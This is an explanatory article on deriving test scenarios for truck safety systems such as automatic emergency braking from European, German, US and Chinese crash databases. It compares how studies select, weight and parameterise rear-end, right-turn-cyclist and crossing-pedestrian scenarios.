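# Deriving test scenarios for truck safety systems from crash databases: how cases are selected and weighted

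## What does a crash record contain, and what is a test scenario?

A heavy goods vehicle (HGV) is a truck with a permissible weight above 3.5 tonnes. In *Exploring European Heavy Goods Vehicle Crashes Using a Three-Level Analysis*, Schindler, Jänsch and colleagues (2022) found that HGVs were involved in 4.5% of police-reported crashes in the European Union between 2010 and 2015, and in 14.2% of the fatal ones. Truck makers fit several systems meant to reduce these crashes. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes by itself when a collision is imminent. Other systems warn the driver of a cyclist beside the cab or a pedestrian in front of it.

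Because nobody can test a truck safety system in every situation a truck may meet, engineers, regulators and vehicle safety rating bodies search records of past crashes for recurring situations and turn some of them into test scenarios. A test scenario describes a traffic situation in which testers try out a system, including starting positions, speeds and movements. There are two kinds of crash records. Police-recorded data cover a great many crashes but include few technical details about each. In-depth data cover far fewer crashes, which specialists have investigated at the scene and studied afterwards.

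### From the police form to the European file

In 2013, in the Hannover area, a truck with a semi-trailer began a right turn at a junction and stopped partway to let pedestrians cross. An elderly woman was cycling in the same direction on the path beside the road. The driver did not notice her and pulled away. Her bicycle hit the side of the cab, the truck's rear wheels ran over her, and she died at the scene. *Pre‐Crash Analysis of accidents Involving Turning Trucks and Bicyclists* (Johannsen, Otte and Urban, 2015) examines this crash and four others case by case.

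Police officers at a crash record the time and place, the road and weather, the vehicles, the people and their injuries, and a code for how the crash came about. In Germany these records go into state files and from there into the national statistics. Each crash is classified by its worst injury. It is fatal if someone dies of it within 30 days, serious if someone spends at least 24 hours in hospital, and slight if the injuries are less severe.

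The European Commission gathers the national files in CARE, the EU's database of road crashes. Its legal basis, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 30 November 1993* (1993), requires member states to send in their data within nine months of the end of the year. The data cover crashes on public roads that involved at least one moving vehicle and killed or injured someone, so crashes that caused only damage are left out.

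CARE holds records of individual crashes, but countries use different crash forms, so the European Commission's *Common Accident Data Set* (2023) sets out a shared coding scheme. It has 77 variables: 13 on the crash, 25 on the road, 18 on each vehicle or pedestrian and 21 on each person. Countries adopt the scheme voluntarily. Participating countries convert their own codes to it and send the Commission four files a year, one for each group of variables. Commission staff check the files, query anything that looks wrong and load the rest.

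CARE would record the Hannover crash only as a goods vehicle with a trailer, turning, a bicycle, and one woman killed. It has a field for the speed limit but none for either vehicle's speed or the truck's weight. Without the weight, a CARE query on trucks includes everything above 3.5 tonnes, from large vans to long-haul combinations. The Commission chose this level of detail deliberately, and its guide describes the data as suited to large-scale analysis but not to reconstructing the scene. Schindler and colleagues wanted only trucks above 16 tonnes, so they had to use national files from Sweden, Spain and Italy, which allow that filter. They had to recode the Spanish and Italian crash types into the Swedish ones before comparing the three datasets.

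The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs two police-based files in the United States. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) covers every fatal crash on public roads. *Crash data analyses*, published by the Dresden crash-research company VUFO, reports around 40,000 such crashes a year. The Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) is a sample of police reports on crashes of all severities, each weighted so that the sample represents police-reported crashes nationwide.

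### What an in-depth team adds

Very few crashes get a second, closer investigation. The Hannover crash did, because it was sampled for the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS). BASt, the federal research institute for roads and transport, and FAT, the research association of the German car industry, started GIDAS in July 1999 with one team in Hannover and one in Dresden. Only crashes with at least one injured person qualify. *Expansion of GIDAS Sample Data* describes how they are picked. Within a shift, the team goes to the first injury crash that the police report and spends about an hour there. When it is ready again, it goes to the most recent one, which leaves it little room to favour spectacular crashes.

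According to BASt's *Accident research*, investigators at the scene document vehicle equipment, damage and injuries, interview the people involved and survey the traces. They later add information from the police, hospitals and rescue services. A single case can include 3,000 variables.

GIDAS now holds more than 42,000 crashes and grows by about 2,000 a year. A third team, from two Munich universities, has been collecting cases east of the city since summer 2023. BASt's *Jahresbericht 2023* reports that in the same year, under the label "GIDAS 4.0", the partners added variables on road infrastructure, psychology, medicine and vehicle technology and adjusted the method. Queries on the new variables will therefore cover only a few years of cases. BASt pays for the Hannover and Munich teams and FAT for the Dresden team, according to BASt's *Jahresbericht 2024*. The Dresden contract now runs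 to the end of 2028.

After the fieldwork comes reconstruction, the calculation of speeds and paths before and during the crash from physical traces, damage and statements. Much of it runs backwards. The vehicles' final positions and the marks leading to them give the speeds just after the impact. Masses and damage connect those to the speeds just before it. Braking marks on the approach then give the speed at which the driver began to brake:

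v₀² = v_c² + 2as

Here v₀ is the initial speed, v_c the collision speed, a the deceleration and s the braking distance. Suppose a truck left 20 m of braking marks while decelerating at 6 m/s² and hit something at 18 km/h (5 m/s). It was travelling at √(25 + 240) ≈ 16.3 m/s, or about 59 km/h, when the braking started. If the driver never braked, this calculation is impossible, and the investigators rely on interviews instead. Some cars now measure speed directly and store it in an event data recorder, a small memory of the last seconds before a crash. VUFO's *Newsletter 2025-2* (2025) reports that the Dresden team tried to read the recorder in 35 cars in 2025 and succeeded in 26.

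### The conflict and the collision

German police files and GIDAS both classify a crash by its accident type, which describes the conflict that led to the crash, at the point when the situation went out of control. A separate entry, the kind of accident, describes the collision that followed. Johannsen and colleagues set out the seven accident types.

| Type | Conflict |
|---|---|
| 1. Driving accident | A driver loses control, with no part played by another road user |
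| 2. Turning off | A vehicle leaving a road at a junction or entrance conflicts with someone travelling along that road, in either direction, pedestrians included |
| 3. Turning into or crossing | A road user who has to give way conflicts with a vehicle that has priority |
| 4. Crossing pedestrian | A vehicle that is not turning off conflicts with a pedestrian on the carriageway who is not walking along it |
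| 5. Stationary vehicle | A moving vehicle conflicts with one that is parked, stopping or manoeuvring to park |
| 6. Moving along the carriageway | Road users travelling in the same or opposite direction conflict |
| 7. Other | Reversing, U-turns, animals, sudden vehicle failure and the rest |

The boundaries between crash types affect which cases a search finds. A crash in which a truck turns right and hits a pedestrian is type 2, so a search for pedestrian crashes under type 4 alone will miss it. A crash in which a truck runs into the tail of a traffic jam is type 6, because type 5 excludes vehicles that are only waiting in traffic.

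German insurers refined the seven types into three-digit codes, which also give the direction of turning and the position of the other party. Codes 241 and 243 stand for a truck turning right across the path of a cyclist who is riding in the same direction on a cycle path or pavement. The Hannover crash is a 243. In Lower Saxony's police files for 2008 to 2013, 22 cyclists died in type 2 crashes with trucks (vans included), and 14 of those deaths fell under these two codes. The single-digit type does not separate such crashes from those involving left turns or oncoming cyclists. Not every German state records the three-digit code.

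For a system meant to prevent crashes, the conflict entry is more useful than the collision entry. Suppose a truck driver brakes hard for a pedestrian who steps into the road, misses the pedestrian, and the car behind hits the trailer. The collision entry records a rear-end crash between a car and a truck. The accident type is 4, because the German rules assign that type even when the vehicle never touched the pedestrian. The collision entry helps someone designing the car's crumple zone, but someone designing the truck's sensors needs to know that a pedestrian walked out in front of it.

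### Replaying the last five seconds

An accident type does not include speeds or timing, so the VUFO team created the pre-crash matrix (PCM) in 2008 to supply them. The PCM is a dataset of simulated vehicle movements over the five seconds before reconstructed GIDAS crashes. Each case contains a digital sketch of the road and the paths taken, the dimensions of the vehicles, and their speed, acceleration, heading and steering angle over time.

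The 2014 version of the matrix left out trucks, and the plan for 2015 included them only when they drove straight ahead, which excluded every right turn. Johannsen and colleagues therefore took the movements of turning trucks directly from PC-Crash, a commercial reconstruction program. They acknowledged that the phase before the impact is less accurate than the rest because physical evidence is lacking. VUFO announced version 5.1 of the format in its *Newsletter Issue 2501* (2025), and a FAT project has been preparing the matrix for more kinds of road user and more complex surroundings.

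Even five cases, all with the code 243, show why the extra detail is useful. In the crash with the semi-trailer, the cyclist was visible to the driver as she approached, but while the truck stood waiting she moved into the blind spot of the main mirror and then of the wide-angle mirror. In a second case, with a garbage truck, the wide-angle mirror should have shown the cyclist throughout the four seconds examined. In a third, with a van, the cyclist was in view through the windows for all five seconds examined. The calculation assumes mirrors that show exactly the field of view the rules require. A better mirror might have helped the first driver but would have done little for the other two, who did not notice the cyclist even though she or he was in view.

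The same data allow counterfactual simulation, which replays a reconstructed crash with a safety system added to see whether the crash still happens. The engineer gives the simulated truck a sensor with a certain range and angle, and the simulation checks at each time step whether the cyclist is within the sensor's view. Once the system's condition for braking is met, the simulation applies the brakes after a realistic delay. The engineer then records whether the truck and cyclist still collide and, if so, at what speed.

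In a replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated vehicle does. *scenario.center* (Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein, 2024), which describes a scenario database at RWTH Aachen University, gives the standard example. If the simulated vehicle brakes where the real one did not, the vehicle behind may drive into it, causing a collision that never took place. The paper's solution is a driver model that takes over from the recorded movement when such a conflict arises.

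### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

A replayed crash is still one crash. To get from there to a test, engineers describe the situation at three levels of abstraction. A functional scenario puts it in words. A logical scenario gives its parameters as ranges or distributions. A concrete scenario gives every parameter one value, so that someone can drive or simulate it. The right turn at the three levels might look like this:

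| Level | Truck turning right across a cyclist |
|---|---|
| Functional | A truck turns right across a cycle path while a cyclist rides straight on in the same direction |
| Logical | Truck at 5 to 20 km/h; cyclist at 10 to 25 km/h; cycle path 0 to 2 m from the road |
| Concrete | Truck at 10 km/h; cyclist at 20 km/h; cycle path 1 m from the road |

The speeds are invented for the example, but the distances come from the five crashes. The cycle path lay directly beside the road in one crash, about 1 m away in another and about 2 m away in the other three.

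A concrete scenario also needs starting positions from which the truck and the cyclist will collide. In the four seconds before impact, a truck at 10 km/h covers about 11 m and a cyclist at 20 km/h covers about 22 m. The cyclist therefore starts about 11 m further from the collision point than the front of the truck, which puts the bicycle alongside the trailer of a long vehicle. If either speed were different, the cyclist would start in a different position relative to the truck, perhaps one that a mirror or sensor covers better.

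Steps of 5 km/h and 1 m turn this logical scenario into 48 concrete ones (four truck speeds, four cyclist speeds, three distances), even without varying the light or the truck's length. With ranges alone, all 48 count as equally likely. Distributions can show which values are common, and if they preserve the links between parameters, they also exclude combinations that rarely occur in real traffic.

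### From records to tests

The work from database to test track usually has six steps, though not always in this order.

1. **Filter.** The analyst keeps the crashes that the system could in principle influence, its field of effect. Schindler and colleagues began with 1,091 trucks above 16 tonnes in GIDAS crashes from 2000 to 2017 and set aside 165 cases, either single-vehicle crashes or ones with an unknown accident type or collision partner.
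2. **Group.** Crashes with the same conflict go together, normally by accident type and by the other party.
3. **Extract parameters.** Reconstructions supply speeds, distances, angles and sight lines, and the spread of each within a group gives the logical scenario.
4. **Weight.** Each case receives a case weight, the number of crashes in the target population that it stands for, because severe crashes are over-represented in the sample. VUFO usually does this before it counts anything.
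5. **Select.** Someone chooses a handful of concrete scenarios out of the many possible ones. The choice may favour the typical case, the most harmful or the hardest to avoid, and these can be quite different crashes.
6. **Test.** The system faces the chosen scenarios on a track, with dummies for the vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists and others without a protective vehicle body), or in simulation.

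The criterion for passing a test depends on who is driving. Some systems assist a driver who remains in charge. UN Regulations 151 and 159 cover the detection of cyclists beside a truck and of pedestrians or cyclists in front of one that is moving off. As Schindler and colleagues point out, they require only that the system inform the driver, and little is known about how drivers behave in the situations where it would do so. AEB brakes the truck, but it is also a backup for a human driver. Crash records suit such systems well because each record starts with a driver who failed to prevent a crash, and the test checks whether the system would have intervened soon enough.

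An automated system that replaces the driver has to handle the whole trip, including the right turns that human drivers complete without incident and that therefore never appear in a police file or GIDAS. The database by Schuldes and colleagues is meant for such systems and is filled with recordings of ordinary traffic.

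## Which conflicts recur when heavy trucks crash?

Schindler and colleagues sorted truck crashes for AEROFLEX, an EU-funded project on more aerodynamic and flexible trucks for long-distance transport. To produce a short list of crashes for the project's safety systems to address, they used CARE, the three national files and GIDAS in turn. Each step gave them more detail but fewer cases.

### Who gets hurt, and where

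CARE lists 462,107 people injured in HGV crashes between 2010 and 2015. Car occupants made up 55% of them, the truck's own occupants 21% and vulnerable road users 16%. Among the 109,825 people who died or were seriously injured, the share of car occupants falls to 48% and that of vulnerable road users rises to 25%. A little over a third of the injured vulnerable road users died or were seriously injured, compared with about a fifth of the injured car occupants.

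That rate depends partly on an assumption, because Italy, Finland and Estonia do not separate serious from slight injuries. Schindler and colleagues counted 14% of the non-fatal injuries there as serious, a share taken from an Italian study. Applying the same share to cyclists and car occupants hides any difference between them in those countries, so the true gap is probably wider.

About 90% of the people killed in HGV crashes were outside the truck, according to *Professional drivers of trucks and buses* (van Schagen and Goldenbeld, 2023), a review for the European Road Safety Observatory. Car occupants made up around half of all the deaths, pedestrians 13% and cyclists 7%. German figures for 2023, which include vans, look similar. Crashes with goods vehicles killed 584 people that year, 116 of them in the goods vehicle, according to *Lkw-Sicherheit*, a briefing from the German motoring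 association ADAC.

In CARE, 78% of HGV crashes took place in daylight and 81% in dry or clear weather. Road type varies much more, at least for trucks of 16 tonnes or more. Motorways account for 19% of their crashes in Sweden, 31% in Italy and 46% in Spain, so a typical truck crash in one country may be fairly unusual in another.

The Italian, Spanish and Swedish national files contain 39,309 crashes with heavy trucks, more than two-thirds of them Italian. Rear-end crashes stand out among all injury crashes. When Schindler and colleagues looked only at people killed or seriously injured, crashes with vulnerable road users and head-on or overtaking crashes became more prominent. Spain also had an unusually high share of single-vehicle crashes. The shared Swedish categories are coarse, and police officers do not always code crashes consistently. Some crashes coded as single-vehicle list injured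 car occupants, although a truck's single-vehicle crash should not involve a car.

### The conflicts in GIDAS

The German data can be divided more finely. Excluding the 165 discarded cases leaves 926 of the 1,091 trucks, each paired with one opponent. When a truck hit several road users, Schindler and colleagues kept the one in the most serious collision. Each row below is one of the seven German accident types.

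| Conflict | Cars | Commercial vehicles | Bicycles | Pedestrians | Powered two-wheelers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driving accident | 39 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| 2. Turning off | 44 | 11 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 125 |
| 3. Turning into or crossing | 81 | 15 | 30 | 0 | 7 | 133 |
| 4. Crossing pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 35 |
| 5. Stationary vehicle | 20 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 37 |
| 6. Moving along the carriageway | 272 | 192 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 488 |
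| 7. Other | 30 | 12 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 51 |
| All | 487 | 250 | 96 | 56 | 37 | 926 |

More than half of the cases are conflicts between road users moving along the same road, and most of those involve a car or another commercial vehicle. Cyclists appear mainly in turning and crossing conflicts.

The project went from this table to an intermediate list of 12 scenarios before settling on three. *Background and Test Scenarios with inherent targets* (Parera, Perez and colleagues, 2019), a project report written in part by two of the same researchers, describes the list, which included cyclists crossing a junction and pedestrians on the pavement beside a turning truck. The team reconstructed all 12 in PC-Crash, partly to see when a pedestrian's or cyclist's head, chest and hip are hit hardest. It had already excluded crashes in which a car ran into the back of a truck, which were outside the project's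 scope, and crashes with powered two-wheelers, which were too few and too varied to form a type.

Schindler and colleagues then settled on three scenarios for trucks of 16 tonnes or more:

- The truck runs into a car or commercial vehicle ahead of it (106 cases).
- The truck turns right across the path of a cyclist riding alongside who means to go straight on (43 cases).
- A pedestrian crosses the road in front of the truck (34 cases).

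Their paper gives these as 11.4%, 4% and 3% of cases, but the rear-end figure is a share of the 926 trucks and the other two are shares of the original 1,091. As shares of the 926 trucks, they are 11.4%, 4.6% and 3.7%. Together they make up about a fifth of the cases.

### Testing the choice

Schindler and colleagues explain the list by frequency and by the severity of crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. Testing how far frequency explains it requires comparing the chosen conflicts with those left out, and some of those counts have to be calculated from percentages. Of the 272 same-road conflicts with cars, 35.7%, or 97, were rear-end crashes, and the truck was the striking vehicle in 54% of these, or 52. Among the 192 same-road conflicts with commercial vehicles, the truck struck the vehicle ahead in 28.1%, or 54. The 52 and 54 add up to the published 106, so the method seems sound. The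 same arithmetic gives 113 trucks struck from behind and 41 trucks that changed lane into a car.

| Conflict | Cases | Share of 926 | On the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning into or crossing, all opponents | 133 | 14.4% | No |
| Another vehicle runs into the back of the truck | 113 | 12.2% | No |
| Truck runs into the vehicle ahead | 106 | 11.4% | Yes |
| Truck turns right across a cyclist | 43 | 4.6% | Yes |
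| Truck changes lane into a car | 41 | 4.4% | No |
| Pedestrian crosses in front of the truck | 34 | 3.7% | Yes |

Schindler and colleagues left out the 113 trucks struck from behind because they wanted crashes that a system on the truck could prevent, and braking the truck does not stop a car from driving into its trailer. The true number of trucks struck from behind is higher than 113, because they counted a crash between two heavy trucks only once, under the striking truck.

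The omission of the 133 crossing and entering conflicts is harder to explain. The opponent was a car in 81 of them and a cyclist in 30, nearly as many cyclists as there were crossing pedestrians. Schindler and colleagues give no separate reason for leaving the group out, but they may have counted conflicts in finer detail. The group mixes trucks that failed to give way with trucks that had priority, and vehicles from the left with vehicles from the right. Divided that way, it would form several smaller conflicts, any of which might fall below 106. Rear-end crashes have fewer variants and would remain a single group. Schindler and colleagues call the rear-end scenario the most frequent overall, which is true only if the crossing and entering group is divided and trucks struck from behind are excluded.

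Truck lane changes meet both criteria that excluded other conflicts, preventability and frequency. The truck makes the manoeuvre, so a sensor on the truck could help, and there are 41 lane-change cases, compared with 34 involving a crossing pedestrian. Under these two criteria alone, the lane change would have been selected before the pedestrian conflict.

The pedestrian conflict was included because of severity and policy. Schindler and colleagues cite earlier research on the severity of such crashes, the larger share of vulnerable road users among severe casualties in the national files, and a 2010 European Commission objective to better protect pedestrians and cyclists. In effect, they divided the opponents into motor vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians and took the most frequent preventable conflict from each group. This is a defensible way to make a short list, and it guarantees vulnerable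 road users two of the three places regardless of the counts.

Severity does not fully explain the list of scenarios either. In the same national files, crashes with oncoming or overtaking vehicles make up a larger share of severe cases than of all cases, yet none of the three scenarios covers them. The reason is probably preventability again, since a truck can do little about a car that strays into its lane. However, a lane-keeping system could act when the truck is the one that strays.

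### Why the drivers failed

GIDAS also codes the causes of crashes, which matter to designers because a warning helps only a driver who has missed something. The coding system, ACAS, follows the steps a driver goes through in handling information. An information access failure means that the driver could not have perceived the danger, for instance because part of the cab hid it. An information admission failure means that the driver could have perceived the danger but did not take it in. Later steps cover misjudging the situation and planning the wrong response. Investigators assign the codes after a structured interview or, if there is none, from police reports and their own opinion. One person can receive several codes, and anyone who did not contribute to the crash receives none.

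Only the Hannover team used ACAS, and only for crashes from 2008 to 2017, so the numbers shrink quickly.

In the rear-end scenario, 60 of the 106 cases have codes. Two of those truck drivers had not caused the crash, and one truck had faulty brakes. The other 57 drivers made a human error, which for about 43 of them was information admission. Those 43 are the 72% of coded cases reported in the paper's abstract. The abstract gives distraction as an example, but the investigators mostly could not identify the kind of admission failure, because many drivers were unavailable for interview or did not remember the crash. The figure supports the claim that these drivers missed something they could have seen, but it is weak evidence that a phone or a screen was the reason.

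In the right-turn crashes, 18 truck drivers received human failure codes. Thirteen (72%) had an access failure, mostly because the truck's bodywork hid the cyclist, and seven had their attention in the wrong place, for example after skipping a last look. At least two drivers must have received both codes. Six cyclists also received a human failure code, three for deliberately breaking a rule, such as riding where they should not have been.

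For crossing pedestrians, the paper reports an access failure for 75% of truck drivers, which is three out of four. In all three cases the truck ran over the pedestrian. More pedestrians (six) than drivers received failure codes.

Even if these cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be wide, at about 47% to 90% for the 13 drivers in 18 and about 19% to 99% for the 3 in 4. The interviews may also be biased, since a driver who has just hit a cyclist has a reason to say that the cab hid the bicycle. In the five crashes that Johannsen and colleagues examined, two drivers had missed a cyclist who was in view. Obstructed view is a plausible main cause of turning crashes, but 18 cases are too few to show how often better sight alone would have prevented the crash.

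### The same question in other data

German police files can be used to check the rear-end figures, but they do not identify heavy trucks. For *Unfallgeschehen schwerer Güterkraftfahrzeuge*, a BASt report, Panwinkler (2018) therefore used vehicle registration data to find trucks above 12 tonnes. He counted 11,261 injury crashes involving them in 2015. These crashes made up 4% of all injury crashes in Germany but 15% of road deaths. He then cross-tabulated accident type with kind of collision and built three scenarios around the largest combinations.

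| Scenario | Crashes in 2015 | Truck mainly responsible | Most frequent error by the responsible truck driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 2,800 | 56% | Too little distance (71%) |
| Junction | 2,318 | 61% | Failure to give way (44%) |
| Lane departure | 3,616 | 55% | Faulty lane change or merging (38%) |

Rear-end crashes, whether the truck strikes or is struck, make up 25% of Panwinkler's total. The share in GIDAS is 24% (219 of 926), which is reassuring because GIDAS samples only two regions.

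The two lists otherwise differ a good deal, although both describe heavy trucks in Germany. Lane departure, Panwinkler's largest group, is not among the three AEROFLEX scenarios. His junction scenario includes the crossing and entering conflicts that Schindler and colleagues left out. But he defined all three of his scenarios by collisions between vehicles or by a vehicle leaving the road, so none includes a pedestrian who walks in front of a truck. He selected scenarios by number of crashes, and too few crashes involve pedestrians for them to show up that way.

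His subgroups also show that crash patterns differ by type of truck. Almost half of the 6,733 articulated lorry crashes happened on motorways. Heavy lorries without a trailer crashed mostly in towns, where junction conflicts were the most common type, and 14% of their two-party crashes involved a cyclist, the highest share of any subgroup. Test scenarios chosen for long-haul trucks may therefore not suit city delivery lorries.

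Police and in-depth investigators can record different causes for the same rear-end crash. In police records, the responsible truck driver typically kept too little distance, while under ACAS the driver typically failed to take in information. Both may be true of one driver, but they suggest different remedies, because a system that keeps the distance acts much earlier than a warning to a driver who has missed the brake lights ahead. Estimates of fault vary even more. Panwinkler found the truck mainly responsible in 58% of crashes. Schindler and colleagues cite a study of Wyoming data that found the truck driver at fault in more than 80% of crashes, and European in-depth findings that put the share at only 25%.

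Lists of common truck crashes from elsewhere in Europe overlap only partly. Van Schagen and Goldenbeld find considerable agreement among studies, including that of Schindler and colleagues, on six common types of HGV crash. Three correspond roughly to the AEROFLEX scenarios, and the others are side impacts at intersections, unintentional lane departure and overtaking errors. In Belgium, De Ceunynck, Slootmans and colleagues, in *In depth investigation of crashes involving heavy goods vehicles*, examined rear-end collisions, blind spot crashes and crashes in which the truck driver wore no seatbelt. The seatbelt group could not serve as a conflict scenario because it is defined by what made the injuries worse.

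*Heavy Truck Pre-Crash Scenarios for Safety Applications Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications* (Toma, Swanson and colleagues, 2014) ranks conflicts in the United States by harm. It uses police reports for 2004 to 2008 from the General Estimates System, the forerunner of CRSS, and includes trucks above 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Its typology divides all crashes into 37 pre-crash scenarios and assigns each crash to only one, in a fixed order, so a crash in which a driver loses control and then hits another car counts as loss of control. The paper measures harm by converting the injuries in each crash into a cost that includes medical care, lost work and lost years of healthy life.

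Rear-end conflicts accounted for 23.5% of the cost, followed by conflicts with oncoming vehicles (22.0%), crossing conflicts at junctions (17.3%), and lane changes and similar same-direction conflicts (13.1%). Ranking by harm rather than by number of crashes makes a large difference. Crashes in which a vehicle changed lane into another numbered 50,690 a year and cost $1.9 billion, or about $38,000 each, while crashes in which a vehicle drifted into oncoming traffic numbered 13,352 and cost $5.0 billion, or about $372,000 each.

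This ranking also leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. Toma and colleagues were looking for crashes that radio links between vehicles could prevent, and pedestrians don't carry transmitters. Their typology has four scenarios for pedestrians and cyclists, but they assigned these to other kinds of system and did not estimate what the crashes cost. As in AEROFLEX, the choice of technology limited which crashes could be ranked.

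For causes, they used the Large Truck Crash Causation Study, an in-depth American study with a nationally representative sample of 963 crashes from 2001 to 2003. Among the truck drivers they analysed, 35% had not watched the road or mirrors adequately and 33% had followed too closely. These data are more than twenty years old. In *Heavy-Duty Truck Study* (2024), FMCSA, the US truck safety regulator, outlined a new investigation of 2,000 fatal crashes in about 30 states involving trucks above 26,000 pounds (about 11.8 tonnes). Data collection is due to start in 2026 and last two years. FMCSA (2025) has promised a public database of the anonymised cases at the end.

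*Data Analysis of Two-Vehicle Accidents Based on Machine Learning* (2025) uses 493 crashes between two motor vehicles from CIDAS, the Chinese in-depth database, covering 2011 to 2022. Nearly 70% were side or rear-end collisions. The sample consists mostly of cars, with some trucks, and excludes pedestrians and cyclists, so it can confirm only that rear-end and crossing conflicts recur between motor vehicles. About 42% of these crashes happened at night or dusk, while 22% of the European HGV crashes in CARE happened outside daylight. Differences in vehicle type and in how each database collects cases could explain some of that gap.

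The Chinese researchers grouped the cases with a clustering algorithm instead of starting from the conflict. They first reduced the number of variables, using road layout as a proxy for the form of the collision, and the algorithm then grouped cases with similar lighting, lanes, vehicle types and speeds. One of the five resulting scenarios is a high-speed crash at night with an injury rate of 52.9%, and another is a lower-speed crash with a rate of 10.9%. These groups describe the circumstances well, but an engineer would still have to add who was crossing whose path before building a test from them.

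*Identifying High-Risk Situations in Right-Turn Phase of Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2025) examines heavy vehicles turning right across the path of cyclists and other non-motorised traffic going straight on. It uses recordings of everyday driving by 121 heavy vehicles in Nanjing, China, and assesses the risk of the turn with and without a blind spot warning.

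## How are rear-end crashes turned into braking tests?

Of the three AEROFLEX scenarios, the one in which a truck hits the vehicle ahead is the easiest to stage. Both vehicles travel in the same lane and direction, neither driver has to time a turn, and a soft dummy car can absorb the impact. But this description is only a functional scenario. A test must also specify the speeds, the gap, what the vehicle ahead does, and the condition of the truck, road and driver. Crash investigators can supply some of these values, but not all.

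| Parameter | What crash investigators can supply |
|---|---|
| Truck speed | A reconstructed speed before the conflict and at impact |
| Speed and braking of the vehicle ahead | The same, if the traces allow a reconstruction of its path |
| Gap between the vehicles | Only indirectly, by running both reconstructed paths back from the impact |
| Lateral overlap | The points where the vehicles hit each other, from the damage |
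| Road grip | The state of the surface, and in-depth teams can take measurements |
| Load | Reconstruction needs the truck's mass, but the GIDAS studies of rear-end crashes do not report it |
| Driver reaction | How hard the driver braked, if at all, but not when he or she noticed the danger |

The driver's behaviour is the least certain part of a reconstructed crash. Tyre marks can show that a driver braked, but nothing on the road shows how long the driver took to react, so engineers have to take reaction times from experiments.

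### The Bosch cases

In 2019, Schmidt, Lich and Georgi of the German vehicle technology supplier Bosch worked through most of this list in *Future Potential of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Heavy Trucks*. They began with 28,225 GIDAS crashes from 2005 to 2018. Of these, 933 involved a truck above 12 tonnes, and in 162 the front of the truck hit the rear of a vehicle in line with it. After weighting the cases to the national statistics for 2017, they estimated that Germany has about 12,500 crashes a year involving trucks of that size, and that about 2,300 of them are rear-end crashes of this kind, which make up the field of effect for truck AEB.

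That estimate may be high. Panwinkler's police figures for 2015 give about 1,570 rear-end crashes in which the truck was mainly responsible. The driver who runs into someone is usually to blame, so the two figures should be closer. But the years and definitions differ, since Schmidt and colleagues looked only at the collision and did not filter by accident type.

Only 2% of the weighted cases happened in a bend with a radius below 500 m, so testing on a straight track leaves out very few of them. The vehicle ahead was a car in 61% of cases and another truck in 36%. Test tracks use a dummy car, which is probably harder for a radar to detect than a truck, because a truck reflects more of the signal.

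The crashes also varied in where they happened and what the vehicle ahead was doing, which makes it harder to choose the tests. Motorways accounted for 48% of the crashes, towns for 31% and rural roads for 21%. The vehicle ahead was already stationary in 41% of cases, moving at a constant speed in 10%, and moving and then braking in 49%.

Among the truck drivers, 66% braked partially, 10% braked fully and 20% showed no sign of braking. The other 4% were accelerating, typically because they pulled away from traffic lights faster than the vehicle in front. An emergency braking system that works only when the driver does nothing would therefore miss most of these crashes.

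### Two studies, two typical speeds

Schmidt and colleagues report a mean initial truck speed of 61 km/h, with a standard deviation of 24 km/h. Schindler and colleagues report a median of 50 km/h for their 106 cases, with a quarter of the trucks above 80 km/h. Both figures come from GIDAS, cover largely the same years and seem to describe the same type of crash, so the 11 km/h difference needs an explanation.

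The difference between a mean and a median could explain part of it, though probably not much. Trucks rarely go faster than 90 km/h, and if the AEROFLEX speeds are spread fairly evenly between the quartiles, their mean is also in the low fifties.

The weight limit cannot explain why the Bosch average is higher. The Bosch cases include trucks between 12 and 16 tonnes, which AEROFLEX left out. Many of these are probably lorries without trailers, which crash mostly in towns, so they should lower the Bosch average.

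The difference in case definition is a better candidate explanation. Schindler and colleagues (AEROFLEX) took their rear-end crashes only from accident type 6 (moving along the carriageway). Schmidt and colleagues (Bosch) took every case in which the truck's front hit a rear end in line with it, whatever the accident type. Their definition therefore includes a truck that hits a car slowing down to turn off, which is type 2, and one that hits a broken-down vehicle, which may be type 5. With this broader definition, Bosch counted 162 of 933 trucks (17%), while AEROFLEX counted 106 of 1,091 (10%). However, neither paper says how fast the additional trucks were going, and crashes into cars waiting to turn off in towns would lower the average speed.

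Weighting can raise or lower the mean speed. Severe crashes tend to be fast, so correcting for their over-representation in GIDAS should lower it. Schmidt and colleagues also corrected for location, which can raise it. If trucks travel at 80 km/h on motorways, 60 km/h on rural roads and 35 km/h in towns, the Bosch mix of locations gives a mean of about 62 km/h, close to the published figure. Moving ten percentage points from motorways to towns lowers that mean by 4.5 km/h. Schindler and colleagues describe no weighting of their cases, so their median reflects the mix that the investigation teams collected.

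The two sets of cases agree better on the speed of the vehicle ahead. Schindler and colleagues found a median of 20 km/h when the conflict began, and most of these vehicles had stopped by the time of the collision. In the Bosch cases, 41% of the vehicles ahead were standing still and the rest averaged 45 km/h, which gives an overall average of about 27 km/h.

The speeds vary so widely that neither 50 nor 61 km/h would make a good single test speed. Both are averages over town and motorway crashes, and few trucks may have been travelling at those speeds. Testing across the whole range of truck speeds avoids this problem, but a rule with one test speed has to favour either town or motorway crashes.

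### Replaying 127 crashes

Schmidt and colleagues had enough information to reconstruct both vehicles' paths in 127 of the 162 cases. The other 35 cases may not be typical, because crashes in which the driver never braked are harder to reconstruct, and automatic braking is needed more in those crashes.

Each simulation starts at least five seconds before the original collision, with both vehicles at their reconstructed speeds. The vehicle ahead brakes as it did in the real crash. A simulated driver who reacts only to the system's warning replaces the real truck driver. The study therefore leaves out anything a watchful driver would have done without a warning.

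The simulated system uses positions and speeds from a radar with a range of up to 200 m to calculate the distance the truck needs to slow down to the speed of the vehicle ahead. It starts emergency braking at that distance, at up to 8 m/s². It sounds a warning 1.4 seconds before emergency braking and starts partial braking, at up to 3.5 m/s², 0.8 seconds before. These lead times were the minimum under the European rules of the time.

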